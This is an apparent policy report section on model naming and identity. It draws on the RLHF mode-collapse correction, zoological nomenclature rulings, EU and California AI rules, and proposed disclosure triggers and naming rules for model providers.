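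Janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* and put a correction at the top. Janus left the rest of the text unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF. Janus also published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* to draw attention to the change. In a comment on the update, a reader reported that OpenAI had just described its methods. OpenAI had trained `text-davinci-002` to imitate answers written by people and model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It had used RLHF for the next model, `text-davinci-003`.

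The correction soon needed qualifying. According to another comment, Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, said the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those were RLHF models, `text-davinci-002` could have acquired its narrow habits by imitating them, so RLHF might have been part of the cause even though OpenAI had not applied it to this model directly.

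Janus's observations remained usable because they described what the model did. The explanation in the old title also persisted, although it should not have. The 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* notes that the connection between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck" and that several later posts assume it.

That post repeated the random-number test on `text-davinci-003`, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Across several prompts, it found no consistent pattern of the trained models being more predictable than the base model. It also gave a theoretical reason to doubt the link between RLHF and collapse. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities, which limits how narrow the answers can become, whereas direct training on examples usually has no such penalty.

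A commenter was unconvinced because they had found `text-davinci-003` much more repetitive than `text-davinci-002` at writing poetry. They suggested that a test of single tokens might miss this, because a model can vary its words and still write the same kind of poem every time. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described an RLHF model with narrower probabilities. RLHF may therefore still cause mode collapse, but Janus's main example was poor evidence that it does.

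Other commenters found a second mistake about model names. The 2023 post had treated `davinci` as the base model for `text-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-003`, but OpenAI had built both on `code-davinci-002`. The researchers added `code-davinci-002` to their comparison. Janus had also relied mostly on `davinci`, so some of the contrast in the original post may reflect the different base models.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI misled its readers. In the 2025 discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), one person calls the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". Another replies that OpenAI told no explicit lie, but did little as an organisation to clear up an easy misreading. The second view fits the 2022 announcement better. The footnote was accurate, but someone reading only the main text would naturally have concluded that customers were using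 models trained with RLHF.

### How the remedies compare with those in zoology

When a name and its specimen don't match, zoologists can apply the name to whatever species the specimen belongs to, replace the specimen, correct its records, or stop using the name. Each remedy has a rough counterpart in the three AI cases.

| Remedy | Example from zoology | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Let the name follow the artifact | Fox moves *tetrataenia* to the peninsula snakes | "Llama 4 Maverick" stays with the released weights |
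| Replace the artifact | The Commission gives *infernalis* a neotype | Prime Intellect restores the original weights |
| Correct the record | Fox works out where Newberry caught his snakes | Janus changes the title and adds a correction |
| Retire the name | Dowling proposes suppressing *sirtalis*, without success | OpenAI withdraws `text-davinci-002` |

Maverick is the closest match. Its name stayed with the weights Meta had released under it, and people who had been using the name for the model in second place had to stop. They had used it that way for only a few days, so nobody had grounds to ask for an exception like the one Barry and Jennings won for the garter snakes.

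Prime Intellect replaced the weights on its servers so that they matched the name again, which is more like moving a museum tag back to the right shell than choosing a neotype. The two repairs are only superficially similar, because the Commission replaces a type so that a name fits the way people already use it. Prime Intellect's repair would also suit the host that apparently served Gemma 4 as Maverick. Google came closer to choosing a neotype when it pointed the name of its March Gemini preview to the May model, but it did so to move customers to a new version, not to protect their existing use of the name.

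In the X-1 example, the wrong weights stayed in place for a year, so Devitt could argue that the name had come to refer to them. The intruder's copy was in place for only 53 hours. Customers of DeepSeek and other hosts were also using the original model under the same name throughout, so even a much longer intrusion at one host might not have changed what the name referred to.

Correcting the record took Janus little effort but had a limited effect. When Fox corrected the origin of Newberry's snakes, he also changed which snakes were called *tetrataenia*, so other zoologists met the correction whenever they used the name. Janus's correction changed nothing that later authors had to use, so people could go on writing about RLHF and mode collapse without returning to the post.

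OpenAI retired `text-davinci-002` for reasons unrelated to the mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set a deadline of 4 January 2024 for customers to switch to a newer model. On the same day, requests for `davinci` were to start going to a new base model. Outsiders would then be unable to repeat Janus's comparison, because `text-davinci-002` would no longer work and `davinci` would lead to a different model.

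The new base model was called `davinci-002`. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* had already used "davinci-002" as shorthand for `text-davinci-002`. A reader who looks up the shorter name will find OpenAI's *davinci-002*, which describes a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models. The reader could easily suppose that Scale AI had tested that model, unless they noticed that the description of the training did not fit. The zoological rule against giving two animals the same name would not have prevented this confusion, because OpenAI gave the two models different names and only Scale AI's abbreviation clashes.

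## Who could rule on what a model name refers to?

Nobody was responsible for sorting out the confusion over `davinci-002`. Zoologists with a comparable problem can take it to the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which has a published procedure for deciding what a name refers to.

### How the Commission reaches a ruling

An applicant who wants a type replaced fills in an ICZN template with the history of the name, details of the existing type, an account of how that type conflicts with usage, and the exact ruling they want. The Commission announces in its journal, the *Bulletin of Zoological Nomenclature*, that it has received the case. From that date until the Commission publishes a ruling, ICZN's *Article 82. Status of case under consideration* requires zoologists to keep to prevailing usage. Cases can stay open for years, as the garter snakes' did, and this rule spares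 people from learning a new name that the Commission may reject.

The ICZN says its commissioners vote on cases every two or three months. Its *Bylaws of the Commission* (2026) give them two months to return each vote and require a two-thirds majority to suspend a rule of the code. If 22 members voted and 13 were in favour, the result would be only preliminary. The secretary would circulate any new comments, explain the consequences of accepting or rejecting the application, and call a second vote, in which it would need 15 of 22 votes. Members may not vote on applications they wrote. If someone discovers during this process that the application was incorrect or incomplete, the secretary can hold back the decision, and the vote is cancelled unless a member successfully appeals.

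Under ICZN's *Article 81. Use of the Plenary Power*, the Commission may suspend a rule and set aside any name or type in a particular case if following the code would cause confusion or make names less stable. ICZN's *International Code of Zoological Nomenclature* (1999) allows this to be done only by the Commission, "never by an individual". When the Commission refuses a request, it must still state which name zoologists are to use.

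The Commission's rulings do not decide how animals are classified. In 1945 it gave the butterfly name *Argynnis* precedence over the older *Argyreus*, but only for people who put both groups in one genus. Anyone who considers them separate genera can use both names.

The Commission has had more trouble with registers. A 1995 draft of the current code would have required zoologists to register every new name, but the drafting committee dropped several such proposals because they were impractical or too few zoologists supported them. Zoology now has an official online registry, ZooBank. *The List of Available Names (LAN)* (Alonso-Zarazaga, Fautin and Michel, 2016) describes a separate inventory of usable names, which grows as zoologists submit parts of it for approval.

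### Who decides for models today

A developer usually does all these jobs for its own models. It chooses the name, keeps the log of changes if there is one, and decides whether a complaint is justified. Customers who objected when Google redirected its dated Gemini name could only complain to Google, which had made the change.

Hosts make their own decisions too, as Tencent Cloud did when it kept an old DeepSeek model under a name that DeepSeek had moved to another model. OpenRouter and Arena are somewhat closer to independent judges. OpenRouter checked Parikh's evidence about the supposed Llama endpoint, and Arena can remove a mislabelled model from its leaderboard. But each controls only its own site, and others can keep using the name as they like.

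A court might have to decide what a name meant if a customer sued over a substitution. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on a MarkTechPost article, the US Federal Trade Commission might treat a poorly disclosed substitution as deceptive. Customers would find it harder to rely on product warranties, because lawyers usually regard access to a model as a service rather than as goods. Much would therefore depend on the contract.

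The report also warns that lawyers may be unable to authenticate AI-generated evidence if they cannot establish which model and version produced it. It cites US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), but under that rule, describing the system is only one way to authenticate evidence. The report mentions no court decision on these points. A ruling would normally settle only what the name meant in one contract, and other customers might have different contracts.

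### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model for the authorities and for businesses that build products on it. Companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code includes a *Model Documentation Form*, and two of the form's entries concern the model's identity.

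In the form's "Model name" field, a company gives a unique identifier and lists the names of the model's publicly available versions. Businesses that build on the model receive this information, and the authorities can request it. The form's example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B", but Meta released both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions under that label, so a reader would need the list of versions to tell them apart.

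Under "Model authenticity" on the form, the company supplies evidence of where the model came from, "where available". The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the company distributes the files, or the endpoint's address if it runs the model as a service. A hash is therefore optional, and an address is a poor substitute. The lab in the X-1 example could have entered the correct address while the endpoint served the wrong weights for a year. Only the authorities can request this evidence, and they must keep it confidential.

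Companies that follow the code must update their documentation when they release new versions, and keep the old editions for ten years after the model went on the market. An investigator could therefore find out what the lab had written about X-1 at a given time, but not necessarily when an alias moved, because the form does not require that information. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation, but anyone can hash their published weights.

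The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Anything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The preview and finished versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash would therefore presumably be one model, although they are two snapshots.

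A researcher cannot use this definition to identify which weights she tested, but it suits a regulator. A company's duties are tied to the pre-training run, so the company cannot escape them by renaming the model. American protection for endangered species "goes with the name", so it lacks this safeguard against renaming.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. The new provider only has to document its own changes, and the form has a field for the model and version the company started from.

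The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that this threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. This test matters because somebody can remove a model's refusals with very little computing. The intruder's copy at Prime Intellect refused almost nothing, yet making it almost certainly took far less than a third of the computing used for the original model.

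These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says it enforces the duties with fines from 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What California asks for

California's law on the most advanced models, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, they must publish a report that gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report need not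 include a hash, a version identifier or the model's name. Developers will name the model anyway, but a family name would satisfy the law.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model meets that description. A developer can therefore set its own threshold, but must keep to it until it publishes a new one with its reasons.

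The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it had applied to the lab in the X-1 example, the lab's safety report would have been misleading, because customers never received the weights the report described. The lab could have relied on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, at least until the auditor told it about the mistake. An unauthorised change to a model's weights is a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or injury.

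Neither the European documents nor SB 53 requires a new name. A company could replace a model's weights, keep the name and comply with both, as long as it updated its documentation and published any report the change required. Both mention technical standards in general terms but don't specify one for naming models, so a standards body could write one.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers cannot tell from words like "substantial" when they have to act. They propose three kinds of trigger, and the table shows how these apply to examples from earlier sections.

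| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | A host's copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stops refusing harmful requests |
| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | A host compresses a model and its answers change slightly |
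| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, tokenizer or similar parts | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period | Anthropic updates Fable 5's biology classifier |

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and expect regulators and companies to negotiate them. The exact figures would matter. For example, DeepSeek's October update raised its Terminal-Bench score by 11.1 points, which would require a new safety evaluation if the threshold were 10 points but not if it were 15.

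The component trigger is the easiest to apply, since an engineer who edits a system prompt knows she has done it. It would also cover changes that largely fall outside current law, because legal duties mostly attach to the model, while customers use the whole served system. But it would not have caught the error in X-1, because the engineers did not know they had loaded the wrong weights. Somebody would have had to run the capability or drift tests on the live endpoint to discover the mistake.

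A company could also keep its scores steady on the chosen tests while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, though they concede that this would only reduce the problem. They expect companies to resist the cost and the extra scrutiny, but point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report changes and sometimes repeat their tests. Their proposal mainly suits hosted services, and they defer open models, which anyone can modify and serve, to later work.

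Outsiders could not check any of this if providers' contracts stopped them from testing, so Abraham and Bucknall pair the triggers with their safe harbour for good-faith testers. They compare it to existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing. Their suggested condition that testers have no commercial aim seems too strict, because it would exclude testing companies such as Vals AI. A requirement to publish methods and results would exclude fewer useful testers.

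### Four draft rules for names

The triggers determine when a provider must test or disclose something, but not when it must choose a new name. The four rules below are a sketch written for this report. No company or regulator has adopted them as a set, although some providers already follow parts of them.

1. A provider never uses a snapshot name for a second artifact, even after retiring the first.
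2. By the day of release, the provider deposits a signed manifest with an outside registry, which publishes the name, the date and the hashes of the bundle. The provider keeps the files for at least ten years.
3. For every alias, the provider publishes a permanent record of the snapshots it has pointed to, with the date and time of each change.
4. The provider publishes a procedure for correcting mismatches. It acknowledges credible reports in public and makes no unannounced substitution while it investigates. It then states which artifact the name refers to and which weights each affected document describes. An outside panel settles disputes and can grant exceptions to the first rule.

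The ten years match the period for which European companies keep their documentation. The ban on unannounced substitutions is adapted from Article 82, except that the fourth rule lets a provider withdraw a model while it investigates, as long as it says so. Zoologists can usually keep using a disputed name for years without harming anyone, but a provider may need to withdraw an untested model immediately.

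In the X-1 example, the lab would restore weights A under the name X-1. Once it had tested B for safety, it could offer B under a new name to customers who preferred it. It would also mark the score of 71 out of 100 as a result for B. Customers who wanted to keep calling B "X-1" could ask the panel for an exception, as Barry and Jennings asked the Commission.

The need for urgent safety fixes is the most serious objection to the first rule. Suppose a provider discovers that a certain prompt makes a snapshot explain how to produce a nerve agent. It can tighten a filter immediately and keep the name, because the name refers to the bundle and the filter is outside it. If it has to retrain the weights, it can release them under a new name and immediately move the alias. Customers who requested the old snapshot directly would then get errors, and some of their apps would stop working. The provider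 could reduce this disruption by letting customers agree in advance to a named successor, which every response would identify. It could also delay publishing the details of the fix to avoid helping attackers.

None of the rules requires providers to keep old versions running, so any objection to the cost of doing so would not apply. Storing a model's files costs much less than keeping processors ready to run them. The rules would preserve what the name in an old paper meant, but a researcher who wanted to run the model again would still depend on the provider.

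Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, since nobody can reconstruct weights from a hash. But matching hashes could reveal that two products share the same weights, which Anthropic has not confirmed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could hide this by adding a secret random number to each set of files before hashing them, and giving the number to an auditor or court if a dispute arose. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise for other sensitive details by letting developers redact trade secrets from their published documents. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The panel would sometimes need more than published documents, and would then have to inspect files in confidence or rely on hardware attestation.

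These rules are harder to game than Abraham and Bucknall's triggers because they contain no threshold. Changing one bit of the bundle creates a new snapshot, so a provider cannot argue that a change was too small to count. The provider could still keep the bundle fixed and change the model's behaviour through the system prompt, so the component trigger would remain useful. It could also list a dozen compressed versions in the manifest and switch between them, unless each response had to identify the version that produced it.

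Thresholds make more sense for testing than for naming. Repeating a long safety evaluation because somebody corrected a typo in a chat template would be wasteful, but giving the corrected bundle a new name takes almost no effort.

Agreeing on who should sit on the panel would be harder. Zoologists elect the commissioners, and any taxonomist interested in names can vote when the Commission fills a vacancy between its general meetings. The people who use model names include competing developers, hosts, customers and researchers, who have no shared organisation to hold an election. The European Commission could introduce the second rule most easily, because its form already includes a name and evidence of authenticity. It would have to make the hash compulsory for hosted models and publish it. Journals and leaderboards could act sooner by refusing results reported without the snapshot, host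 and date.
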